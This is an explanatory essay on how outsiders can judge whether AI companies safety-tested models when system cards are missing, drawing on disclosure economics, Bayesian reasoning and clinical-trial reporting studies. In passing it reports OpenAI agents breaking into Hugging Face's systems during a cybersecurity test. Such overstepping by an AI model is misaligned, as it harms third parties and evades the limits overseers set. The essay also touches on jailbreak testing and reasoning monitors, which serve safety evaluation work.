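# Missing safety reports and missing safety tests: how to judge what AI companies did before release

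## What do AI companies publish about safety testing, and what can be missing?

Companies that build large AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, and many publish some of what they find, mainly in a *system card* (some companies call it a model card). This document comes out with the model and describes its safety tests, their results and its safeguards. But some models come out with no card, some get one later, and some cards leave out a risk that competitors cover.

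When a company releases a model without a public safety report, outsiders can directly observe only the missing report, which is called *non-disclosure*. The company may have run no tests, or it may have spent months testing and kept the results private. In the first case, nobody knows how dangerous the model is. In the second, somebody inside the company does, and everyone else has to trust that person's judgment. Governments, customers, journalists and the groups that publish *scorecards* (ratings that compare companies on their safety practices or disclosures) have to decide which happened, often from documents alone.

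### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after describing much of its *pre-release testing*, the safety testing that a company finishes before it makes a model available outside the company. OpenAI's own account of this testing comes from *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before the launch, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

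OpenAI began checking Astra before most of its own staff could use the model. Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It then added alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model keeps to the limits people set for it) that Astra had to pass before it could be used more widely inside the company as a coding agent.

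*Dangerous capability evaluations* test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company's *safety framework* is a written policy on which risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches one. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra also did well on that version, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. After further trials led by experts, OpenAI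 rated Astra as Critical, making it the company's first model to reach that level.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test, so that a low score is not due to weak testing. For example, one of Astra's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, and OpenAI treats 80%, the experts' consensus score, as the mark to watch. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions because of its safety training. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90.00%, above the mark. Even with such adjustments, OpenAI described its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do.

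Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of its models, without the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the company ran capability tests at the highest reasoning effort and ordinary safety tests at the lowest, because most use happens at the lowest setting.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to test whether its protections work. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cybersecurity set, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

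OpenAI also arranged *external testing*, in which people outside the developer test the model before or after release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran four evaluations of how well people could monitor the model's reasoning. It did not complete the ones in which the model works as an agent, and it said that a lack of time had limited the depth of its analysis.

Over several weeks, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then released the model in stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI published the system card on the day of release and has changed it several times since. On September 22, for instance, it corrected some health scores that came from a misconfigured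 test. Anyone who judges a company by its system card should therefore note which version they read.

### What goes into a card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, before today's general-purpose models existed. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original template has a section for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for reporting safety tests. Companies have largely had to decide for themselves what belongs in a model card.

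At the long end is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas:

- evaluations under the company's safety framework, which it calls the Responsible Scaling Policy
- cybersecurity
- responses to harmful requests
- safety when the model acts as an agent
- alignment
- the model's own welfare
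- general capabilities

On biological weapons, a reader can find the threshold, the tests, the model version tested, the scores and the company's conclusion. For example, Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks would be notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.

Anthropic's card for the previous generation was even longer, at 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review on the forum LessWrong. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 cards and reports an average of about 30,700 words. Anthropic's cards raise that average. The longest OpenAI card in the collection, Astra's, falls below it at 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index by the same group. Some cards consist mostly of capability benchmarks, while others give far more room to safety, and the number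 of quantitative tests ranges from a handful to dozens.

AI companies publish less about safety testing for image and video generators than for text models. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, examined the documentation of 14 popular image and video generators. Midjourney, Pika, Luma and Grok Imagine had no public card. Among those with one, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. *Position* warns against treating missing documentation as proof that safety measures are missing.

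Safety information may also appear outside a model's card. Anthropic publishes separate risk reports, which cover all its models at once and come out on their own schedule. It also reserves the right to skip expensive studies, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not advance the frontier. If a smaller model's card includes no uplift trial, the company may have skipped it under this previously announced policy.

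### Where the expectation comes from

A few companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Publishing one became a general expectation in May 2024, when 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The British government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that developers without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France.

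In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system". They also promised to report publicly on capabilities and limitations, but set no deadline for reporting on a given model. They may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

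A signatory breaks the commitment if it releases a frontier model without assessing it, but one that assesses the model, briefs its government and publishes little can at least argue that it has complied.

Company policies and then legislation have since reinforced the promise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published safety framework in December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks address when or how often to run evaluations, and seven address how to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose models that covers some of the same topics.

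### Six situations that outsiders can confuse

A company might release a model without a model card, or with an incomplete one, for several quite different reasons.

| What happened in the company | What the public sees at release | What the public may see later |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | No card, or a card without the risk in question | Usually nothing |
| Testing too narrow or weak to inform a decision | Scores, or a bare statement that tests took place | Outside testers may find abilities that the company missed |
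| Testing only after release | No card | A card, perhaps without test dates |
| Testing before release, results unpublished | No card | Nothing, unless the company or a tester speaks up |
| Testing before release, results published late | No card | A card, perhaps without test dates |
| Results published with a risk area or classification left out | A card with a gap | Perhaps an updated card or a separate paper |

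On the day of release, four of these six histories can look the same. A card published a month later only partly helps, because the company may have been slow to write up old tests or may have run new ones after the release. Only the dates of the tests would show which.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking together on March 5, 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, searched for public safety results on Pro and found none. They acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested Pro internally, but said they would bet significant money that it had not tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking.

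Readers of the post then pointed out something the two had missed, that the Pro versions are probably the same underlying model as the ordinary versions, set up to work through a problem several times in parallel and pick the best result. OpenAI had said this about an earlier Pro version, o3-pro, and had referred users to the card for o3. It had also explained that it did not rerun its safety evaluations for the Pro version of GPT-5 because it considered the ordinary version's results "strong proxies". It made an exception for biology, where it measured the Pro version separately because GPT-5 was close to the threshold.

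Mahajan and the co-author corrected the post but kept their recommendations, since nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had made a similar check for GPT-5.4 Pro. Keeping them seems right. The correction makes the gap less alarming because a closely related system was tested, but it does not show that anyone tested the product itself. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made a related complaint about o3-pro. He argued that if the company skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should say so.

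Gaps inside a card are more common and easier to overlook. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed the dangerous capability evaluations that eight developers had reported for their leading models. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help attackers with chemical or biological weapons, but did not give their scope or method. xAI published biology, chemistry and cybersecurity results for Grok 4, but did not say how it classified them under its safety framework. Anthropic described its biological tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at length, but the institute recorded no evaluations for chemical risk. The institute entered "Not Mentioned" under every risk for DeepSeek's R1, which is accurate because DeepSeek may have run tests that it did not report.

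The institute also found that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported tests for deceptive behavior but didn't explain how they were done. Google's researchers had described the method in a separate paper.

### Tested, tested well, and acted on

Even a complete card mainly shows whether a company tested its model. Readers also need to know whether the tests were good and whether the results affected the release, because a company can do well on one of these three points and badly on another.

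*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardizing how developers report evaluations, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, although the score measures only how complete the documentation is. Outsiders often cannot check the quality of the testing. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, found that people outside Anthropic could not reproduce several of the company's strongest benchmark results because they depend on internal tools or very large computing budgets. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. The center also criticized how Anthropic presented worse results on some safety measures, which the company disclosed but placed beneath a reassuring headline.

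Anthropic certainly tested Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and the tests seem to have affected its release. The company held a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed wide internal use, then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Because of those findings, it gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive work, although its safety framework did not require the restriction. Anthropic was less sure about the quality of its testing. It wrote that it had discovered oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and that it was not confident it had found all such problems.

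A restricted release does not prove that a test result led to the restriction. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes this to a request from the US government, which had seen the models' capabilities in advance.

Safety work can also have its largest effect when it prevents a release, leaving no release to document. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns raised by researchers, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated comparison of coverage in 15 news outlets. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so OpenAI would get no credit for that decision in a count of published cards.

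## How strongly does a missing report suggest that testing was skipped?

A missing safety report makes it less likely that an AI company tested its model, because a company that skipped testing has little to publish. How much less likely depends mainly on how often companies that do test publish no report. Outsiders seldom know how often this happens, and it can vary a lot between companies.

### Putting numbers on silence

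Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose an outsider who follows a hypothetical lab puts the chance that it has done serious testing on its next model at 0.8, and the model then comes out with no report. To revise the 0.8, the outsider has to estimate how likely it was that no report would appear if the lab had skipped testing, and how likely if it had tested. The first probability seems to be about 0.95, since a few labs that skip testing will publish a thin model card anyway. For the second, 0.2 is a starting estimate.

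Suppose that out of 1,000 releases like this one, the lab tested before 800 and published nothing for 160 of those. It skipped testing before the other 200 and published nothing for 190 of those. The lab therefore tested before 160 of the 350 releases with no report, or about 46%. The outsider was fairly sure at first that the lab had tested, but after finding no report, thinks it slightly more likely that it hadn't.

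The same calculation as a formula, reading the vertical bar as "given":

P(tested | silent) = P(silent | tested) × P(tested) / [P(silent | tested) × P(tested) + P(silent | untested) × P(untested)]

= 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.35 ≈ 0.46

Suppose instead that the lab publishes very little about any of its models, and releases no report for 90% of the models it has tested. Then 720 of the 800 tested releases have no report, as do the same 190 untested ones. The chance that the lab tested a model with no report is now 720 out of 910, or about 79%. The outsider's estimate was 80% before looking for a report, so the outsider has learned almost nothing from its absence.

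The table gives the result for other starting points. The chance of silence from a lab that skipped testing stays at 0.95 throughout.

| Chance of testing before the silence | If a lab that tests is silent 20% of the time | 60% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A missing card is stronger evidence of skipped testing at some labs than at others. If a lab has published a card with each of its last ten major models and releases the next one without, outsiders have good reason to worry. If a lab has never published a card, one more missing card should barely change their estimate of the chance that it tested. But that estimate should probably start below 0.8 if they have never seen any sign of testing at the lab.

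The silence rate also depends on the kind of release. A missing card for GPT-5.4 Pro, a close relative of a model that OpenAI had tested, is weaker evidence of skipped testing than a missing card for a new flagship would be. The kind of release also matters for single tests within a card. Given Anthropic's announced policy, a missing uplift trial in a smaller model's card is no surprise, although in this case Anthropic probably did skip the trial.

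Repeated missing reports are easy to overcount. Suppose a lab releases ten models without a report, and an outsider thinks a lab that tests would publish no report 60% of the time. If the outsider updated separately on each missing report, their estimate of the chance that the lab tests its models would fall from 0.8 to about 0.04. That would be right only if the lab had decided separately each time whether to publish. If the lab decided once, years ago, not to publish safety results, the ten missing reports amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

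The longer a report is missing, the more strongly its absence suggests that testing was skipped. On release day, many labs that tested may still be writing up their results. If 60% of the labs that tested have published nothing that day, but only 20% are still silent three months later, the chance that a silent lab tested falls from 0.72 to 0.46 over those months.

So far the example treats all tested models alike. Suppose that 600 of the 800 tested releases had reassuring results and 200 had worrying ones, and that the lab published no report for a tenth of the reassuring results and half of the worrying ones. That leaves 60 releases with reassuring results and 100 with worrying ones unreported, the same total of 160 as before. Adding the 190 unreported releases that had no serious testing makes 350. A missing report still leaves a 46% chance that the lab tested, but it lowers the chance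 that the lab tested and got reassuring results from 60% to 17%. The second chance may matter more to somebody deciding whether to rely on the model.

### Why economists once expected almost everyone to disclose

According to a well-known argument in economics, a lab with reassuring results would always disclose them. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how sellers reveal quality, traces the argument to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. Buyers assume the worst of firms that stay silent, so the best firm discloses its quality to set itself apart. The second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until all but the worst have done so. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

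Smith's Stanford University course notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give an example using students' grades. Grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and any student can show employers a genuine transcript for free. Suppose that at first only students with 3.8 or more do so. Employers then know that the silent students fall between 2.0 and 3.8, and treat each of them as a 2.9, the midpoint. Every silent student above 2.9 would do better by showing a transcript, so they all do. The remaining silent students fall between 2.0 and 2.9, so employers treat them as a 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 comes forward. After another round the figure is about 2.2, and it keeps falling until employers treat silent students as having the lowest grade, 2.0.

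The process can't stop partway, with only the students below some cutoff grade staying silent. Employers would assume that a silent student had the average grade of that group, which is always lower than the cutoff, so the best of the silent students would always gain by revealing their grades.

If AI labs behaved like these students, a missing report would be a very bad sign. A lab with excellent safety results would publish them so that customers could distinguish it from other labs, a lab with good results would then do the same, and only labs with terrible results or none would stay silent. In the Bayesian example, the silence rate for labs that test would drop close to zero.

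Dranove and Jin note that voluntary disclosure falls well short of this in many markets, and they list eight assumptions the argument needs. Among other things, disclosure has to be free, sellers have to know their own quality, buyers have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and quality has to lie on a single scale that everyone reads the same way. AI safety results fit that last condition badly, because a perfect score on a hacking test alarms a safety researcher but may attract a customer who wants a strong security tool. So when OpenAI published Astra's ExploitBench score, it was both reporting a danger and advertising a product.

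The argument also requires that the audience can trust what is disclosed. Smith's students show real transcripts, and in the business version an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit keeps firms honest. System cards are harder to trust because outsiders often cannot reproduce the results in them. A lab with excellent results therefore gains less from publishing than the student with a 3.8 does.

### The cost of publishing

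Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 showed what happens when disclosure costs something. In Smith's version of their models, a firm discloses only if its quality is above a threshold T, where

T − c = the average quality of all firms below T

and c is the cost. In the grades example, charge each student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points to show a transcript. The threshold comes out at 2.6. The silent students average 2.3, and a student with exactly 2.6 ends up with 2.3 either way, by keeping quiet or by paying to disclose. About 30% of students now stay silent, and the best of them are well above the bottom. Raise the cost to a full grade point and nobody discloses at all. Employers then learn nothing from silence.

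Writing and checking the card takes up staff who could be working on the next model, so an AI lab in a hurry may release the model first and publish the card later. Haste isn't necessarily an innocent explanation, though, because a lab with no time to write up its tests may also have had no time to run them properly. Haste makes a missing card more likely whether or not the lab tested, so knowing that a lab was in a hurry is little help in judging whether it did.

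In notes on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu links delays in company accounts to competition. As a disclosure becomes less useful to competitors, publishing it harms the company less, so the threshold for publishing falls. An AI lab might likewise hold back a report at launch and release it once rivals have caught up, so a late report doesn't necessarily mean that the testing was late.

Some test details are dangerous to publish, such as the questions in a biological weapons test or the specifics of an unpatched software flaw. That is a good reason to leave those details out of a card, but not to publish no card at all, because a lab can still give a test's name, date, score and conclusion. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards include much of this information for their biology tests.

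Legal risk is harder to weigh because it can either discourage or encourage disclosure. A lab's lawyers might worry that a published finding will be used in a lawsuit as proof that the lab knew of a danger. But Smith notes that managers may disclose bad news because they fear being sued for withholding it. Which fear is stronger probably depends on whether the lab expects its internal results to come out anyway.

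Dranove and Jin describe a model by Grubb (2007) in which a seller with good results this year keeps quiet so that buyers won't expect a report next year, when results might be worse. A lab that publishes its first detailed card sets a similar precedent, because people will expect the same for later releases.

For AI companies, the most carefully studied motive for withholding safety findings is to avoid helping rivals. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a lab that has found solid evidence that its own AI system is dangerous. If the lab publishes a warning, defenders can patch software or tighten access, which makes an accident less likely. The lab benefits too, since an accident could hurt the whole industry. But a competitor also reads the warning. Because dangerous findings are more common in advanced systems, the competitor infers that the lab may be ahead,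 and may speed up its own research in response. More advanced labs have more to lose from this, so in Ding's model they stay silent more often.

Invented numbers can illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose publishing a warning is worth 4 units to a lab, and checking and redacting the report uses up between 0 and 10 units, with every value equally likely. A rival that speeds up sets an advanced lab back 3 units and a less advanced lab 1 unit, and rivals speed up after 57% of warnings. The advanced lab then publishes only if checking and redacting uses up less than 4 − 0.57 × 3, or about 2.3 units, which happens 23% of the time. The less advanced lab publishes 34% of the time. Both labs stay silent in most cases, even though both have tested and found something.

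Ding opens with a real case, OpenAI's response to Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and the company soon expanded its own program for giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. Ding acknowledges that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published its warning despite the competition, so fear of helping rivals doesn't always keep a lab silent. Ding's model covers only labs that have found a danger, so it does little to explain a missing report on an AI model that passed its tests comfortably.

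### Hiding among labs that never tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. His answer, according to Smith, is that the audience can't be sure the manager has any information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none.

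In the student example, suppose disclosure is free again but one student in five has no transcript yet. An employer can't tell whether a silent student has poor grades or no transcript. Smith's equation then gives a cutoff of about 2.62, and students with grades below it keep quiet. Around 45% of the silent students have no transcript, and the other 55% are hiding a poor one. If half of all students have no transcript, the cutoff rises to about 2.83, and about 71% of the silent students have no transcript.

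This model is the closest to the problem with AI labs, because the audience has to guess whether evidence exists. The student without a transcript corresponds to the lab that never tested. When many labs skip testing, a lab with alarming results can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. The public then misses out on both the tests that were never run and the results that other labs hide. If everyone knew that a lab had tested, it could no longer hide this way, and people would ask what it had found.

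The comparison is imperfect because a lab without test results usually chose not to get them. A student without a transcript is not particularly at fault, and in Dye's model the uninformed managers have average news. Dranove and Jin describe research by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and by Shavell (1994) showing that sellers may gather less information if they have to publish whatever they find. A drug company, for example, might limit its studies of side effects. An AI lab that expects strong pressure to publish bad results has a similar incentive to run fewer or easier tests.

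Smith's rule of thumb is that disclosure costs are the likelier reason for silence when managers clearly have the information, while Dye's model may fit better when outsiders can't tell whether they have it. By this rule, if a large lab with a safety framework and a long record of cards omits one, outsiders should look first for a disclosure cost, such as haste or competition. If a developer has never described a safety test, they should seriously consider that it may not have run any.

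Neither kind of model explains how often firms publish bad news. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often managers issue disappointing forecasts. Managers may issue them because they want a reputation for candor or fear lawsuits. AI labs also publish unflattering results, such as Astra's Critical rating and Anthropic's two high virology scores. Bad results make a lab more likely to stay silent, but silence doesn't prove that it had bad results.

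### When nobody is paying attention

Unraveling works only if the audience thinks less of a seller that doesn't disclose its quality. Otherwise, a seller of middling quality has no reason to disclose. Dranove and Jin give the example of restaurants, which usually did not display their hygiene reports until regulators made them. Patients may also assume that their own hospital is above average whether or not it publishes its ratings.

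People seem to be too trusting even in very simple settings. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not skeptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Such feedback is rare with AI releases, because most people who use a model released without a card will never find out what the lab knew about it.

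*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the real product. Participants did decision tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, they used the AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to make up for a doubling in the number of poor systems. The researchers decided what participants saw, so the experiment did not test whether suppliers would disclose on their own. The results do suggest that a supplier with a poor product could do quite well in a market where nobody publishes information about quality.

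Safety researchers, journalists and governments notice missing cards, but they account for a small part of a lab's income. If paying customers choose models by price and ability, a lab with good safety results gains little by publishing them. Dranove and Jin also mention that every cigarette manufacturer avoided disclosing long-term harms, even if its own brand was less harmful, because the subject could put people off smoking altogether. An AI lab that discovers a weakness common to all current models may avoid disclosing it for a similar reason.

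These reasons make it unlikely that the silence rate for labs that test is close to zero. But most of them explain a missing 30,000-word card better than a missing one-paragraph summary. A lab could write a paragraph in an afternoon listing the tests it ran and their dates, without revealing anything hazardous or much that a rival could use. If outsiders ask for that and the lab still says nothing, they can fairly take its silence as stronger evidence of skipped testing than the missing card alone. The paragraph wouldn't prove that the lab tested properly, though, because a lab that hadn't could write one too.

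### Clinical trials, where researchers could check

Medical researchers have the same problem on a smaller scale. A well-run randomized trial assigns patients to treatments by chance and hides the next assignment from those enrolling patients, so that the staff can't steer healthier patients toward the new drug. Many published trial reports don't mention this second safeguard, called allocation concealment, so readers have to guess whether the researchers skipped it or just didn't report it.

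Reviewers often score an unreported safeguard the same as a skipped one. For example, *The quality of reporting of RCTs used within a postoperative pain management meta-analysis* (Borg Debono, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) gave a trial no points for a key safeguard if the trial's report was ambiguous about it.

*Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) tested that habit. It covered all the published phase III trials that the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network of North American cancer researchers, had finished since 1968. It compared the 56 trial protocols, the detailed plans that researchers write before a trial starts, with the 58 resulting papers. Every trial had used allocation concealment, but only 24 of the papers (41%) mentioned it. In 44 cases, researchers had calculated in advance how many patients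 they needed, but they reported the calculation in only nine.

So researchers who had used allocation concealment failed to mention it 59% of the time. If 59% replaces the 20% in the invented example, the chance that testing was done, given no report, rises from 0.46 to about 0.71.

These trials were unusually good, though. The group and the US National Cancer Institute both reviewed each protocol before the trial began. Because every trial concealed allocation, a report that didn't mention concealment could never have been a sign that it was missing. Handoll (2004) argued in *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, a letter replying to the study, that an established and motivated group like this one is likely to design its trials well, and that other disciplines do worse. Two of the seven researchers also worked in the group's own statistical unit. Soares and colleagues warned that their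 sample might not be typical, and cited an earlier study of 63 breast cancer trials that had concluded that faulty reports did reflect faulty methods.

A broader sample gave a less clear answer. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols and the published reports* (2005) covers 102 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995. For 96 of them, the published paper left unclear whether the researchers had adequately concealed allocation. The protocols showed adequate concealment in 15 of those 96 trials (16%) and inadequate concealment in one, but were also unclear for the other 80. Looser criteria for adequate concealment raised the 16% to 40%. The 80 unclear trials may still have concealed allocation, so even a researcher who has the internal plan may not be able to tell what a trial did.

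Another approach is to ask researchers what they did. *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment* reports answers from researchers who ran 98 trials. Among those whose papers didn't say whether they had concealed allocation, 96% said that they had. That figure rests on their word, and few researchers would want to admit that they had left out a basic safeguard.

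The answers about other safeguards are more useful for thinking about AI. When a paper did not say whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, only 20% of authors said they had kept patients unaware. When a paper did not say whether the people assessing the outcomes knew, 79% said they had kept them unaware. A missing report could therefore mean that a step was probably taken or probably skipped, depending on the safeguard. Keeping patients unaware is often difficult or impossible, for example when one of the treatments is surgery. By analogy, if a card omits a cheap automated test that the lab runs on every model, the lab probably ran it, but it is more likely to have skipped an expensive study with human volunteers that the card omits.

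Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2008), in *An assessment of the quality of randomised controlled trials conducted in China*, reviewed 307 trials published in 2004. Nearly two-thirds did not report how patients were randomized, and none mentioned allocation concealment. Zhang and colleagues would not conclude that the trials were bad, because readers can't directly infer how well a trial was run from how well it was reported.

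Wu, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals*, checked whether trials reported as randomized really were. They searched a Chinese database for trials of 20 common diseases published between 1994 and mid-2005, and found 3,137 whose authors described them as randomized, or 3,054 after removing duplicates. Trained interviewers phoned the authors to ask how they had assigned patients, and reached those responsible for 2,235 trials. Only 207 of these trials had used an accepted method of randomization. That is 9.3% of the trials whose authors were interviewed, or 6.8% of all 3,054 if every trial whose author refused or couldn't be reached counts as a failure. The often-repeated figure of about 7% comes from the second, harsher count.

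Wu and colleagues checked authors' claims that their trials were randomized, so their study is better evidence about bare assurances than about silence. Of the authors interviewed, 86% had misunderstood what randomization requires, and 5% knew that their trial didn't qualify but called it randomized anyway. An AI lab could similarly misunderstand what a thorough safety evaluation requires and describe a few weak tests as one. A sentence in a launch post such as "we tested the model extensively" is therefore weak evidence of thorough testing, even if the lab believes it.

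The trials of drugs awaiting approval were the only group in which every trial passed. The Chinese regulator had to approve their designs before they could begin. The American cancer trials had also gone through outside review. In both studies, having someone outside the research team review the plan beforehand predicted good methods better than anything in the published paper.

AI labs differ from these researchers in two ways that limit the comparison. First, Soares and colleagues had a dated protocol for every trial. A safety framework lists risks and thresholds, but it usually isn't a plan for testing a particular model, and outsiders can rarely see such a plan if one exists. Second, the cancer researchers left single facts out of papers they published, often because the facts seemed routine. Publishing no safety report at all is a bigger omission, and someone at the lab has probably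 made a decision about it. Soares and colleagues didn't study omissions of that kind, since they excluded the three trials that the group had finished but never published.

An AI lab sells the model it tests and loses revenue for every week that testing delays the release, whereas the cancer network was not selling the treatments it tested. This financial interest should lower the starting estimate that a lab tested thoroughly, but it also gives a lab that did test more reasons to withhold the results. With only a dozen or so leading developers, the sample is too small to work out how often labs test without reporting the results. Outsiders can instead look at individual releases where the lab published more later, and check whether its tests predated the launch.

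## What came to light after Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were released without reports?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 with no system card, and published one six weeks later. In between, people argued publicly about whether the company had run any dangerous capability evaluations. The card shows that it had run several by August 20, but not that it ran any of them before the release.

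### The dispute over Grok 4

*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported on July 17 that xAI claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details. xAI did not respond when asked whether a card existed or would be published, and it had not published safety tests for earlier Grok models either. In 2023, several rivals had promised the White House that they would publish reports on their major releases. xAI had made no such promise, but it signed the Seoul commitments a year later.

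Some of the sharpest criticism of Grok 4's release came from rival labs. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that there was no system card and no information about any safety tests, according to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. He added that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said that, unlike xAI, they at least assessed safety before deployment and documented what they found. Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, but anyone could check their main complaint, that xAI had not published a system card.

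Other critics made the stronger claim that xAI had run no dangerous capability evaluations. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and a safety adviser to xAI, replied that this was "false". He said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

An adviser is well placed to know whether tests took place but also has a reason to defend the company. The denial was specific enough that xAI's staff could have contradicted it, so it is less likely to have been an outright falsehood. But the claim was also very weak, because a single multiple-choice test on virology would have made it true.

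The critics who made the stronger claim read too much into the missing card. xAI had never published one, so its absence was weak evidence for that claim, although the company had shown so little sign of testing that some doubt was reasonable. According to Nolan, Marks asked more useful questions about which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

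### What the Grok 4 card contains

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has about seven pages of text and the date August 20, 2025. It answers the question of which evaluations xAI ran fairly well.

xAI tested how often Grok 4 would help with crimes by writing harmful requests and translating them into several languages, which produced thousands of queries. The model answered almost none of them, and jailbreaks raised the share it answered to 1% at most. On AgentHarm, a test that asks a model to carry out malicious tasks in several steps, it complied 14% of the time.

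xAI removed the safeguards for its dangerous capability evaluations. The main results for the version it sells to developers were:

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | Find mistakes in biological lab protocols | 47% | 38.4% |
| VCT (text questions only) | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 60% | 22.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry part | Answer questions on hazardous chemistry | 83% | Not given |
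| CyBench | Solve 40 hacking challenges without hints | 43% | Not given |

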